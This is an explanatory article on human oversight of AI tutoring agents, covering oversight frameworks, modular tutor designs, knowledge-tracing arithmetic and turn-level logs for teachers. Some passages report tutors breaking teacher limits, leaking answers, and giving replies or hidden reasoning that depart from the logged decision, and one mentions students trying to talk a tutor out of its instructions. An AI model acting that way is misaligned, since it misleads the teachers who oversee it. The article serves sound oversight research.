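# Making AI tutoring agents transparent to teachers: logs, inspectable steps and oversight

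## What it means to oversee an educational agent

An educational agent is a program, built on a large language model, that helps people learn or teach by giving hints, explaining concepts, checking solutions or commenting on written work. Overseeing one means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In a classroom, the teacher does most of this work, while the developers who maintain the agent can examine and repair it.

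A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Developers steer it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the student does not see. Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance* that this steering matters in education because developers tune most public models to be as helpful as possible, so a student who asks for the solution to an exercise will usually get it.

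A language model becomes an agent when someone sets it up to choose and carry out several steps, such as classifying a request, looking something up and replying. A turn is one student message, the agent's reply and everything the agent does in between. *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists memory, the use of outside tools and planning among the abilities these agents draw on. The 52 studies in *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) cover uses as varied as a chat and quiz tutor for high school science, a role-play partner for English learners in virtual reality and a tool that evaluates open-ended answers.

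### One equation and one hint

A student has to solve 3(x + 2) = 21, writes 3x + 2 = 21, and asks the agent for the answer. The 3 should multiply both terms in the bracket, which gives 3x + 6 = 21 and x = 5, but the student's line leads to x = 19/3. This mistake is listed in a well-known catalogue of algebra errors, and *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2026) labels it "ignoring distribution". Instead of giving the answer, the agent suggests that the student look at the bracket again and ask what the 3 multiplies.

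Before a tutoring agent replies to a student, it may classify the message as a request for the answer, compare the student's work with a worked solution, look up the student's earlier mistakes and choose a hint over an explanation. The student sees none of these intermediate steps, and the teacher sees them only if a developer has built a way to show them. The student, teacher and developer could each reasonably want to know something different about the reply.

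- The teacher might ask whether the agent spotted the missing multiplication or sent a stock hint. Why a hint, when this student has made the same mistake all week? Can the agent explain the rule next time?
- The developer might ask which instructions and which version of the model produced the reply, how the agent classified the message, and whether it worked out 3x + 6 correctly along the way.
- The student might ask whether the line is wrong, why the agent will not simply give the answer, and who else can read the conversation.

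### Transparent, inspectable, overseeable

Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin (2022), in *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education*, define transparency as a process that makes information, decisions and assumptions available to the people concerned and improves their understanding. The second half of the definition does a lot of work. It makes transparency relative to a person, and the same product can be clear to an engineer and a black box to a teacher. Other writers use the word more narrowly. For Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, transparency is the disclosure of a system's technical properties, and explainability goes further, to the reasons behind its decisions. (The vocabulary trips up specialists too: Kieser and his co-authors later added a note to correct their own account of how an earlier taxonomy used these terms.)

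A decision is inspectable for a person if they can find and understand its inputs, steps and result. An agent is overseeable by a person if they can understand it well enough, and change or stop it soon enough, to prevent harm. An agent can be transparent in some respect and still fail one or both tests.

If the school's agent keeps a complete log of every turn and its intermediate steps, thirty students who each send twenty messages in a lesson produce 600 turns and, at four steps per turn, 2,400 log entries. A developer looking for one bad hint can find it there, but a teacher realistically can't, so in practice only the developer can inspect the decision about the equation. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026), a project that began with design sessions with four instructors and two students, treats reading full chat logs across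 many students as impractical in everyday teaching.

A teacher can understand an agent's decision without being able to change it. For example, a line beside a hint may explain that the agent chose a hint because the course settings withhold answers. The teacher knows that this student has already had four hints about brackets and needs the rule explained, but may have no remedy except to e-mail the vendor. *Humanwashing* (2026) connects this kind of confusion between being informed and having control to the loop metaphor. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, whereas a control loop gives a person a part in what the machine does next.

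A teacher who has a stop button but no information about the agent's work can switch it off for the whole class but cannot tell when it has begun to accept a wrong equation, such as 3x + 2 = 21, as correct. So the teacher either leaves the button alone or presses it on a false alarm and takes help away from everyone.

Reading the reply alone will not always reveal the fault either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which is about software developers, notes that agents can produce right outputs for wrong reasons, so people have to review the working as well. The hint about the bracket suits this student, but an agent that sends the same hint whenever an equation contains a bracket would also have sent it. That agent would send the same hint to a student who expanded the bracket correctly and then made a mistake in the subtraction.

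### Four conditions, and a teacher with thirty students

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or its effects. They consider its main purpose to be to reduce risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

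Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its consequences. An observer lacks it, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem. A teacher in the room is closer to the admissions case, because they can repair most of the damage from a bad hint by walking over and explaining the step. If the student gets the same hint while doing homework at nine in the evening, the teacher can act only through settings chosen beforehand or a correction the next day.

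Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. A mathematics teacher can see at a glance what is wrong with 3x + 2 = 21, but it is harder to know which of thirty screens to look at. Teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers configure chatbots, wanted help with this. They wanted to see which students were ahead, behind or struggling, without getting too much information.

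Self-control is the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A teacher's attention is more likely to fail because too much else is happening. While teaching at the board or settling a quarrel, the teacher can look at the screen for only a few seconds.

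The fourth condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their due weight. Conflicting roles can undermine it. The paper's example is a hiring manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. A teacher who uses the agent to free up time for a small group has a milder conflict, since looking for faults takes up the time the agent was meant to save.

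According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A school that names a teacher as overseer but supplies neither a readable view nor a working control has therefore not made that teacher responsible, in this sense, for the agent's mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control. They define oversight as monitoring combined with intervention, and judge it by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. This test is harder to pass than a checklist of the overseer's powers, but it is also much harder to measure. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs.

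### Why people dispute human oversight

Sterz and colleagues take seriously critics' doubts that people can oversee AI systems at all. Evidence is lacking that people and AI systems can reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. Some people rely too heavily on a system and miss its errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), for example, were often highly confident while overlooking silent defects in an agent's code. Others trust a system too little and override correct outputs. Training and confidence scores help in some studies but not in others. Critics also fear that an overseer in name only serves mainly to make a flawed system look legitimate.

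It is also ironic that organisations often bring in AI to improve on human judgement and then appoint the same humans to check it. This objection seems weaker in tutoring, where a school typically turns to an agent because one teacher lacks the time to give thirty students immediate individual feedback, not because the teacher doesn't know the subject well enough. But overseeing the agent also takes up the teacher's time.

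On the other side, Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators did catch the errors of automated systems. They also describe a promising division of labour in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes ahead; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting people's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues conclude that the results are mixed, which seems right, and that the debate cannot progress until people agree on what effective oversight is.

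### In the loop and on the loop

A teacher could approve every message before the student sees it, or let the agent reply and step in when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these arrangements by the human's causal role. A human is in the loop if the system cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system produces output on its own but the person can prevent or change it from outside. They regard the "human oversight" that laws require as a strict form of being on the loop, in which the person must be prepared and able to intervene effectively.

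Requiring a teacher to approve every reply is less safe than it sounds. If thirty students each send a message every two minutes, the teacher has four seconds per reply, which is too little time to read an algebra exchange properly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

Gabelmann and colleagues expect educators to work mostly on the loop, which means they set objectives, watch for patterns and can intervene in more detail when needed. This is reasonable because one poor hint about one equation does little lasting harm, and Kieser and colleagues count automated feedback among the low-stakes uses of AI in education. The problem is more serious when twelve students all forget to distribute the 3 and all receive a hint about subtraction. The teacher can then explain the rule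 to the class, and the developer can repair the agent. Gaube and colleagues assign these two responses to separate layers of oversight, a real-time layer that corrects single outputs and a systemic layer that changes the system itself.

Authors use these phrases differently. Chaudhry and colleagues use "on the loop" for a person who evaluates an AI system's decisions before they take effect, which is closer to what Baum and Laux call "in the loop".

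### From specialist transparency to visible teaching decisions

Chaudhry and colleagues also proposed three tiers of transparency, each including the requirements of the one before. At Tier 1, AI researchers know the model, its settings and how its makers processed the data. Tier 2 extends to educational technology experts and adds accuracy figures, fuller documentation and explanations of which factors mattered most. Tier 3 extends to educators and parents and adds explanations in plain sentences, thorough tests with sample users, and a responsible person trained in where the system can go wrong. AI practitioners told the researchers that they put little effort into transparency because schools did not ask for it.

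*Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education* (Yan, Sha and colleagues, 2023) applied these tiers to 118 peer-reviewed papers published from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 109 reached Tier 1 at most, so they were transparent only to AI specialists. The other nine reached Tier 2, often because students or experts had evaluated the finished system's output. None reached Tier 3. The count is now mainly of historical interest because the search closed a month after ChatGPT's release and 74 of the studies used their models to classify text.

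Developers have since made the teaching decision itself easier to see. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from general prompts such as "be Socratic" to explicit teaching acts and plans that people can inspect and score. Some tutors now choose the teaching act before writing the reply. The modular tutor of Gabelmann and colleagues sends each request to a component for hints, explanations or feedback, and logs that route.

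Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring systems and found an explicit teaching policy in 62 of them, but an explicit estimate of what the student knows in only 20. Fourteen studies used that estimate to choose the next action. Only nine combined the estimate, an action that depended on it, an explicit policy and a measured outcome for the learner or the task. In the equation example, a teacher would therefore often find a stated rule for giving hints, but no recorded estimate of how well the student understands brackets to compare the rule with. Adak and colleagues add that an inspectable policy can still pick the wrong action on a given turn. None of the seven elements they coded covers whether a teacher can read the agent's choice or change it.

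## Structuring the agent so that its decisions can be read

A teacher can read an agent's choice of help only if the agent makes that choice separately from writing the reply. A single-prompt tutor does not separate the two. It uses one prompt for every kind of request, which may include instructions to explain concepts freely, withhold answers, check solutions and keep students on topic. A modular tutor first decides what kind of help to give, then passes the request to a component built for that purpose.

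### One prompt for everything

Suppose the student who wrote 3x + 2 = 21 asks a single-prompt tutor for the answer. The tutor's software sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply. A developer can store the input and the reply, but there is no recorded decision to give a hint, because no part of the program had to make that decision before the model started writing. If the reply gives away x = 5, the developer cannot tell whether the model misread the message, overlooked the rule against giving answers, or started a hint that revealed too much.

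Asking the model afterwards why it gave a reply produces an explanation that may not match what led to the reply. The developer could also tell the model to write a label such as "hint" before each reply. This leaves a record, but nothing in the program forces the reply to match the label.

Repairs are difficult too. Gabelmann and colleagues argue that a developer who edits a single prompt to correct one behaviour risks disturbing the others. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *EduWild*. They studied chatbots that college teachers had configured by writing a prompt, usually with a syllabus, rubric or other file attached, and analysed 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, mostly students. They used a language model to label the failures, after its labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 45 conversations. In 53.8%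 of conversations, the chatbot skipped steps that the teacher's prompt required, and in 16.6% it overstepped a limit set by the teacher. Incorrect content appeared in 10.1%. A teacher who wrote the prompt can therefore still be wrong about what students receive.

Liu and colleagues then gave ten of the chatbots extra instructions to prevent the six most common failures, along with a stored list of the steps each teacher wanted. In a trial with 200 college students who played the intended users, the average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. But the chatbots gave answers away too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the instructions against excessive questions and support made the chatbots more likely to give answers. With 100 conversations in each group, the rise could be due to chance, and because the trial tested all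 the additions together, it is unclear which one was responsible.

The same trial shows that better instructions can greatly improve a single-prompt tutor without any modules. Direct comparisons of the two designs are scarce. *Learning to Prompt* (2026), a study of high-school tutoring, compared a router that picks a prompt to suit the situation with two fixed prompts. Across 390 simulated scenarios, the router averaged 0.694 on a score of teaching quality, while the fixed prompts averaged 0.640 and 0.647. The router also avoided the very low scores the fixed prompts sometimes received. A pilot of *ITAS* (2026), a tutor with separate agents for video, code and other material, found no mix-ups between these areas in 334 chat messages, but had no single-agent version for comparison. For now, the case for splitting up a tutor rests more on being able to see its decisions and repair them one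 at a time than on better teaching.

### MALA: a module for each kind of help

Gabelmann and colleagues built Modular Artificial Learning Assistance (MALA) for students working through exercises. A language model classifies each message and sends it to one of four modules, each with its own system prompt.

- The hint module takes requests for a starting point, a next step or the whole solution. It first writes hidden reasoning about the student's progress and the smallest piece of information that would help, and then writes the hint.
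- The explanation module answers questions about concepts, in a short and structured message.
- The feedback module takes full or partial solutions. It reasons about the student's work, labels it correct, partially correct or incorrect, and only then writes a reply. Its prompt includes a sample solution.
- The fallback module handles everything else, including attempts to talk the tutor out of its instructions.

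The design follows from six requirements, which Gabelmann and colleagues regard as necessary for a responsible educational system but not sufficient.

- Differentiated pedagogical control: hints, explanations and feedback stay distinct, so that each can have its own rules.
- Preservation of epistemic agency: the student does the reasoning instead of receiving a finished answer.
- Process-level transparency: learners and educators can find out why the agent offered a hint, say, and not an explanation.
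- Effective human oversight: educators stay mostly on the loop but have ways to step in, for example by flagging a type of exchange for review.
- Explicit handling of value conflicts: the designers decide openly what happens when a student wants the answer and the course wants the student to practise. MALA's designers send such requests to the hint module.
- Anticipatory robustness and revisability: the designers expect misuse and error, and build in ways to notice and correct them early.

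Because MALA logs each message's route, a developer can trace a wrong reply to one part of the system. In the equation example, the developer could use the log to distinguish four faults that might look similar to a student.

| Fault | Log entry | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| The student needed a hint but got an explanation | Route: explanation | The classifier |
| The hint gives away x = 5 | Route: hint | The hint module's instructions |
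| The agent accepts 3x + 2 = 21 | Route: feedback. Label: correct | The feedback module's checking step |
| The agent praises the line as correct | Route: feedback. Label: incorrect | The feedback module's wording step |

A developer who finds a wrong label in the log still does not know why the classifier assigned it, because the classifier is as opaque as any other language model. But the classifier is easier to test than a model that writes free-form replies. It has only four possible labels, so the developer can run a few hundred sample messages through it and count the mistakes.

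Some messages fit more than one module. The student in the example has submitted a line of work, which suggests feedback, and asked for the answer, which suggests a hint. Either choice is defensible, but only the feedback module is certain to check the line. The modules are also less independent than the design suggests. A developer can rewrite the hint module's prompt without changing the other modules, but if they all run on the same language model, updating that model may change how every module behaves.

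Gabelmann and colleagues tried MALA, running on GPT-4o, during the last three weeks of a statistics course for computer science undergraduates. They recorded 62 usernames and 128 conversations, 97 of which went beyond a single exchange. They used GPT-5 to rate each conversation, and it rated 63% as resolved or partly resolved. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody checked GPT-5's ratings against human ones. The trial also did not test whether teachers could oversee the system, since nobody asked an educator to find the cause of a bad reply or to correct a module. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, on which the whole scheme depends.

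### ES-LLMs: rules choose and a language model words

*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes a system in which sets of rules choose the teaching action, and a language model is used only at the end to word the result. The system's name, Ensemble of Specialized LLMs (ES-LLMs), is a little misleading, because the specialists are the sets of rules.

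Each set of rules proposes an action. FeedbackBot can confirm or correct an answer, ScaffoldBot can offer a minimal, medium or full hint, MotivatorBot can encourage, and TutorBot can move on to the next problem. An orchestrator, an ordinary program and not a language model, ranks the proposals by layer, with safety first, then assessment, feedback, scaffolding and motivation. A higher layer can suppress a lower one. For example, if a student asks for help before trying anything, EthicsBot denies the hint even if ScaffoldBot proposed a full one.

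GPT-4o mini then receives the decisions in order, a short summary of the situation, and an instruction to combine the decisions into one reply without changing them. If the language model is unavailable, the system uses ready-made sentences instead, and the decisions remain the same. A developer can therefore explain a hint by pointing to a rule and the numbers that triggered it, such as one attempt so far and an estimated mastery of 0.215.

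#### How the system estimates mastery

That estimate comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and keeps a running probability that the student knows it. Besides a starting value, it needs three numbers for each skill, which *pyBKT* (2021), a software library for fitting such models, defines as follows.

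- Slip is the probability that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly.
- Guess is the probability that a student who does not know the skill answers correctly.
- Learning is the probability that a student who does not yet know the skill knows it by the next step.

Suppose the system puts the probability that our student can distribute a factor over a bracket at 0.40, with slip at 0.10, guess at 0.20 and learning at 0.15. The student writes 3x + 2 = 21, which is wrong. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) gives the formula for this case:

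P(knows, given a wrong answer) = P(knows) × slip ÷ [P(knows) × slip + (1 − P(knows)) × (1 − guess)]

Of 100 students like this one, 40 would know the skill, and 4 of those would slip and answer wrong. The other 60 would not know it, and 48 of them would fail to guess correctly. Only 4 of the 52 wrong answers would come from students who know the skill, so the probability that this student knows it drops to 4 ÷ 52, or 0.077.

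The method then allows for the chance that the student has learned something from the attempt. In the standard model, as the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) sets it out, this step adds the learning probability for the share of students who did not know the skill:

0.077 + (1 − 0.077) × 0.15 = 0.215

One wrong line has cut the estimate from 0.40 to 0.215. Three correct answers in a row would raise it to 0.62, 0.90 and then 0.98, which is above the 0.95 threshold at which TutorBot moves on.

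A mathematics teacher can check this arithmetic by hand, which is an advantage over an estimate made inside a language model. The estimate can still be wrong. The method registers only whether an answer is right or wrong, so if the system files expanding the bracket and subtracting under one skill, a student who expands correctly and then slips in the subtraction gets the same reduction as for any other wrong answer. The method also assumes the same slip, guess and learning values for every student, however careful they are.

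Badly fitted values can make a mistake raise the estimate that a student knows the skill. With slip at 0.60 and guess at 0.50, the wrong line would raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.44 before the learning step, because a student who knew the skill would be more likely to get it wrong than one who did not. *StanBKT* (2026), a newer tool for estimating these parameters, prevents this by capping both slip and guess at 0.5.

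#### What the tests of ES-LLMs measured

Kadir compared ES-LLMs with a single-prompt tutor that used the same language model. In 2,400 simulated runs, ES-LLMs followed the teaching rules, such as requiring an attempt before a hint, 100% of the time, and the single-prompt tutor followed them 62.4% of the time. The perfect score mainly confirms that the software works, since the program blocks any action that would break a rule. The 62.4% figure is more informative because it suggests how often a small model breaks such rules when no program enforces them. Kadir notes that a more carefully prompted tutor might have changed the comparison.

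Simulated mastery, the paper's own measure of learning, rose more with the single-prompt tutor, by 0.70 against 0.40. Kadir attributes this to excessive help that inflates short-term results. That is plausible, but the simulation cannot confirm it, because the simulated students were built on Bayesian knowledge tracing and no real student took a later test without help.

Two of the paper's ratios do not follow from its averages. Kadir reports that the single-prompt tutor gave 12 times as many hints, but the averages of 6.8 and 0.44 hints per dialogue give a ratio of about 15.5. Kadir also reports a mastery gain per hint of 0.33 for ES-LLMs and 0.10 for the single-prompt tutor, a 3.3-fold improvement. Dividing the average gains by the average numbers of hints gives 0.91 and 0.10, a ninefold difference. Averaging the ratios from individual dialogues could give 0.33, especially if dialogues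 without hints count as zero, but the paper does not describe doing this. Both sets of figures show a higher gain per hint for ES-LLMs, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

The human evaluation is more persuasive. Six educators and educational researchers compared 24 pairs of dialogues without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred ES-LLMs in 132 of 144 comparisons (91.7%) and the single-prompt tutor in 10, with two ties. The 144 judgements are not fully independent because they cover only 24 scenarios, all of them in middle-school mathematics. The reviewers judged the quality of the tutoring, so whether a teacher could use the logs to find a faulty rule remains untested.

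### Evidence, decision, feedback

Fixed rules suit problems with a known set of steps. More open tasks, such as building a simulation, may have many acceptable routes and no simple count of right and wrong answers. For these tasks, *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets language models interpret the student's work and choose the help, but has them write down a justification at each of three stages. The evidence stage turns what students do and write into claims about what they understand. The decision stage picks a teaching policy based on those claims, and the feedback stage puts the policy into words.

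For the equation, the evidence might be that the student multiplied x by 3 but not the 2. The decision might be to probe the student's understanding, and the feedback might be a question about what the 3 multiplies. A teacher who knows that the student miscopied the line can dispute the evidence. Another teacher may accept the evidence but dispute the decision, because they think the student needs the rule explained.

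Cohn and colleagues built Copa, a virtual peer for pairs of students who program the motion of a truck or a delivery drone. Three component agents gather evidence in the background. One looks for problem-solving strategies, such as systematic trial and error or building without testing. Another judges what the students are doing, such as exploring or debugging. A third compares their program with an expert's and retrieves relevant physics. A fourth agent chooses the policy and writes the reply. The researchers combined these two jobs to keep delays short, so the decision and its wording are less separate in practice than in the three-stage scheme.

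Thirty-three pairs of students aged 15 and 16 used Copa in a high school science class in Nashville over six weeks, producing 238 turns. As pairs completed more of a task, Copa probed their understanding less (a correlation of −0.34) and more often suggested an action (0.33) or pushed them further (0.42). These correlations are modest on a scale from −1 to 1. Students also asked for help less often as they progressed, and explained their code correctly more often when Copa probed them. The results are consistent with help that adapts and then fades, but students who are nearly finished may need less help anyway. The study also had no control group, and its lead author taught the classes.

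The researchers also tested whether the written record is consistent. They measured how many key words from the students' logged actions reappeared in the evidence, and how similar in meaning the evidence was to the decision and the decision to the reply. The scores were 0.43, 0.64 and 0.48, and they fell to 0.21, 0.39 and 0.24 when the researchers shuffled the records so that the pairs no longer belonged together. The stages of a turn are clearly related, but two texts can resemble each other without one having produced the other, and a reply can share most of its vocabulary with a policy that it violates. Adak and colleagues propose a more demanding check in which someone changes the estimate of what the student knows and sees whether the help changes too. In ES-LLMs a developer can find the answer in the rules, whereas with Copa someone would have to run the experiment.

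Students rated Copa's questions as appropriate (3.81 out of 5) and thought-provoking (3.88). They were less convinced that Copa understood what they were doing (2.69) or that its suggestions were useful (2.77). Three educators who discussed the findings with the researchers agreed that students often just want the right answer. That may partly explain the low ratings, but students may also have rated Copa's understanding low because the evidence stage was sometimes wrong, which they are well placed to notice.

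### The costs of separating decisions from words

Rules that are easy to read can still be clumsy in practice. Some of Kadir's reviewers preferred the single-prompt tutor on trivial problems such as 1 + 1, where ES-LLMs gave unnecessary support. A rule that requires an attempt before any hint also treats a student who doesn't know how to begin the same as one who just wants the answer, and either can get past it by typing a random number.

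Rules also often fail to classify the messages students write. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) describes a chatbot for a French-language university course on database design. Before it generates any text, the chatbot identifies the type of question and the course concept involved. A rule-based router looks for characteristic verbs, connectives and phrases, and can use a language model when these provide too little evidence. The researchers tested the rules alone on 195 real messages from 24 students, and 133 were left unclassified. Of these, 37 were off-topic or social and were correctly left unclassified, but the other 96 were questions about the course. Requests for an explanation were the most common kind of question, and the rules recognised only 9% of them.

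Language models covered far more of the questions but made mistakes that were harder to notice. The best of the three that Brisson and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched both the type of question and the concept on 64% of messages. It is an old, light model, and a current one would probably do better. When the rules fail to recognise a question, the system can ask the student to rephrase it, but when a language model assigns the wrong label, the system uses the wrong material and still produces a fluent reply. If a router mistakes the request about 3x + 2 = 21 for a general question about brackets, the student may get an accurate explanation that never mentions their error, and a teacher who reads only the reply will find nothing false in it.

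Applying the rules first and using Gemini only for the questions they could not place gave slightly worse results than using Gemini alone, because the rules made some mistakes that Gemini would have avoided. To prepare the rules, the instructor also had to divide the course into 43 concepts and mark each passage as a definition, a rule, a warning or one of six other types. Another course would need the same preparation.

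Splitting the agent into separate steps doesn't have to make it slower or more expensive to run. ES-LLMs used 590 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per turn, compared with 1,300 for the single-prompt tutor, because its wording model received a short summary instead of the whole conversation.

The most awkward problem for a teacher who relies on the log is a reply that departs from the recorded decision. If the log shows a minimal hint but the student received x = 5, the record is worse than useless because it gives false reassurance. Inquizzitor, an earlier agent from the same research group as Copa, shows how far replies can diverge from instructions. In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents*, Cohn, Rayala and colleagues told it to suggest concrete next steps when it discussed assessment results with 104 sixth-graders. Depending on the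 assessment, 51% to 57% of its messages contained no such step, according to a language model that the researchers had checked against human judgements. Not every message needs a next step, but a teacher who had read only the instructions would have expected many more messages to include one.

A program can check the wording of a reply before the student sees it. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) tested this on 599 draft replies by Gemini 3.5, each with a set limit on how much it could disclose. A majority of three AI judges flagged 181 drafts for revealing too much. A strict automatic check then replaced any draft that broke its rules with a prepared response. The majority flagged none of the resulting replies, though at least one judge still flagged 237. But the check replaced 581 of the 599 drafts, including at least 400 that the majority had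 not flagged, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

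## Recording each step of a turn

An automatic check can stop a revealing draft before the student sees it, but the developer still has to find out which part of the agent produced it. To do that, the developer needs a record of what the agent did between the student's message and the reply.

Some tools record only the conversation. *LLteacher* (Furfaro and Mosciatti, 2025) describes a homework tool for university statistics that stores every exchange, and the instructor reads the whole chat when grading. Furfaro and Mosciatti call this full transparency into the student's learning process. That description is fair, but the instructor learns much less about the agent, because the chat contains each hint without the reason for it.

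### What a log can hold

A tutoring agent can produce or consult most of the following in a single turn. The third column applies only if the developer has built a view for teachers.

| Step | Question it answers | Who can read it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student message | What did the student ask or submit? | Student, teacher, developer | It leaves out any work on paper |
| Prompt version | Which instructions applied? | Developer, and a teacher who wrote them | The model may not have followed them |
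| Retrieved material and answer key | What information did the agent have? | Teacher, developer | The model may have ignored it, or the key may be wrong |
| Intent label | How did the agent classify the message? | Teacher, developer | One label can hide a second purpose |
| Student-model estimate | How well did the agent rate the student's knowledge? | Developer, and a teacher who knows the scale | 0.215 looks more exact than the evidence for it |
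| Teaching action | What kind of help did the agent choose? | Teacher, developer | The reply may not carry it out |
| Hidden reasoning | What did the model write before replying? | Developer, sometimes only as a summary | It may sound right and have had little effect on the reply |
| Tool calls | What did the agent look up or calculate? | Developer | The result may be correct for the wrong question |
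| Messages between agents | What did one component pass to another? | Developer | Two components can agree because they share a mistake |
| Safety checks | Which rules did a draft pass or fail? | Teacher, developer | A pass covers only the faults the check looks for |
| Rejected drafts | What did the agent nearly send? | Developer | A reader may take it for something the student saw |
| Final text | What did the student receive? | Student, teacher, developer | A good hint can follow from a bad diagnosis |
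| Human edit | What did a person change, and when? | Teacher, developer | "No edit" can mean approval or that nobody looked |

The prompt version is easy to leave out of a log. LLteacher's instructors can rewrite the base prompt or switch to another model from a settings page. If an instructor rewrites the prompt on Wednesday and the software keeps only the latest version, nobody can trace Tuesday's replies to the prompt that produced them. LLteacher also puts the instructor's solution in the prompt and tells the model never to reveal it. When a tutor built this way reveals an answer, the developer needs to know which solution was in its prompt.

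Intent labels vary between systems. *REAT* (2026), a framework for mathematics tutoring, has eight, with separate labels for debugging, guessing, asking for a hint and asking for the answer. Because one message can fit several labels, the log should allow more than one per message. *REAT* used three annotators to judge whether the system's inferences about students were plausible, and describes this as a coarse check. A plausible label can still be wrong, even if a second language model gives the same diagnosis. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on diagnosing students' errors in school mathematics, makes the point about agreement in its title.

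Doing nothing is also a teaching action, one of the six in *DICE* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell when a student needs help. If the log covers only the turns in which the agent spoke, a developer cannot distinguish a decision to stay silent from a crash. *DICE* also bases the right action on where the student is relative to the current subgoal, not just on whether a number looks correct. Suppose another student divides both sides of 3(x + 2) = 21 by 3 and writes x + 2 = 7. The line is correct, but the agent marks it wrong because it does not appear in an answer key that begins by expanding the bracket. A developer who can see that the agent's subgoal was "expand the bracket" will understand the mistake.

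Logs should include the full text of messages between agents, because one agent's summary of another's message can leave out something important. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) describes a research system whose tutor consists of two agents, an "ego" and a "superego". The system stores every exchange between them word for word, with the agent's name, the round and the time. A researcher can trace any output back to the exact prompt, model configuration and dialogue that produced it.

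### A complete record for the equation

The record below is an invented example for a tutor that separates its decisions from its wording. The student is working on 3(x + 2) = 21.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Turn | Student s-4821, conversation 37, turn 6, 10:14:07 |
| Student message | "3x + 2 = 21. can you just tell me x" |
| Prompt versions | Classifier 12, hint module 8, wording 5 |
| Model and settings | Requested: tutor-large. Responded: tutor-large-2026-11-03. Temperature 0.3, limit 120 tokens |
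| Retrieved material | Exercise 14 and its key: 3x + 6 = 21, 3x = 15, x = 5. Course rule: no full answers |
| Intent labels | Submits work; asks for the answer |
| Tool call | Algebra checker: 3(x + 2) expands to 3x + 6, which does not equal 3x + 2 |
| Student-model estimate | Expanding brackets: 0.40 before, 0.215 after |
| Teaching action | Minimal hint. Subgoal: expand the bracket |
| Hidden reasoning | "The student multiplied x by 3 but not the 2. Point to the bracket without giving the 6." |
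| Message from hint module to wording model | Ask what the 3 multiplies. Do not state 3x + 6 or x = 5 |
| Rejected draft | "The 3 multiplies the 2 as well, so you get 3x + 6." |
| Safety checks | Draft 1 failed: gives the corrected line. Draft 2 passed |
| Final text | "Look at the bracket again. What does the 3 multiply?" |
| Human edit | None. No teacher opened this turn |

The last entry distinguishes a teacher who read the hint and left it alone from one who never opened the turn. A blank field would not show this difference, and only the first teacher has given some evidence that the hint was acceptable.

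The rejected draft is also useful because it shows that the wording model stated 3x + 6 although the hint module's message ruled that out. If the developer finds that most first drafts fail this check, the wording model's instructions need revising, even though students see only acceptable hints.

### One bad reply, three causes

Suppose the student had instead received "Good start. Now subtract 2 from both sides." Following this advice gives 3x = 19 and x = 19/3. The student would see the tutor approve their line and then lead them to a wrong answer. At least three faults could produce this reply, and a teacher can use the log to tell which one occurred.

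| Log entry | Wrong intent label | Poor hint | Contradictory wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent label | New exercise | Submits work; asks for the answer | Submits work; asks for the answer |
| Algebra checker | No call | The line is wrong | The line is wrong |
| Estimate after the turn | 0.40 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Teaching action | Minimal hint | Minimal hint | Minimal hint |
| Message to wording model | Next step: remove the 2 | Next step: remove the 2 | Ask what the 3 multiplies |

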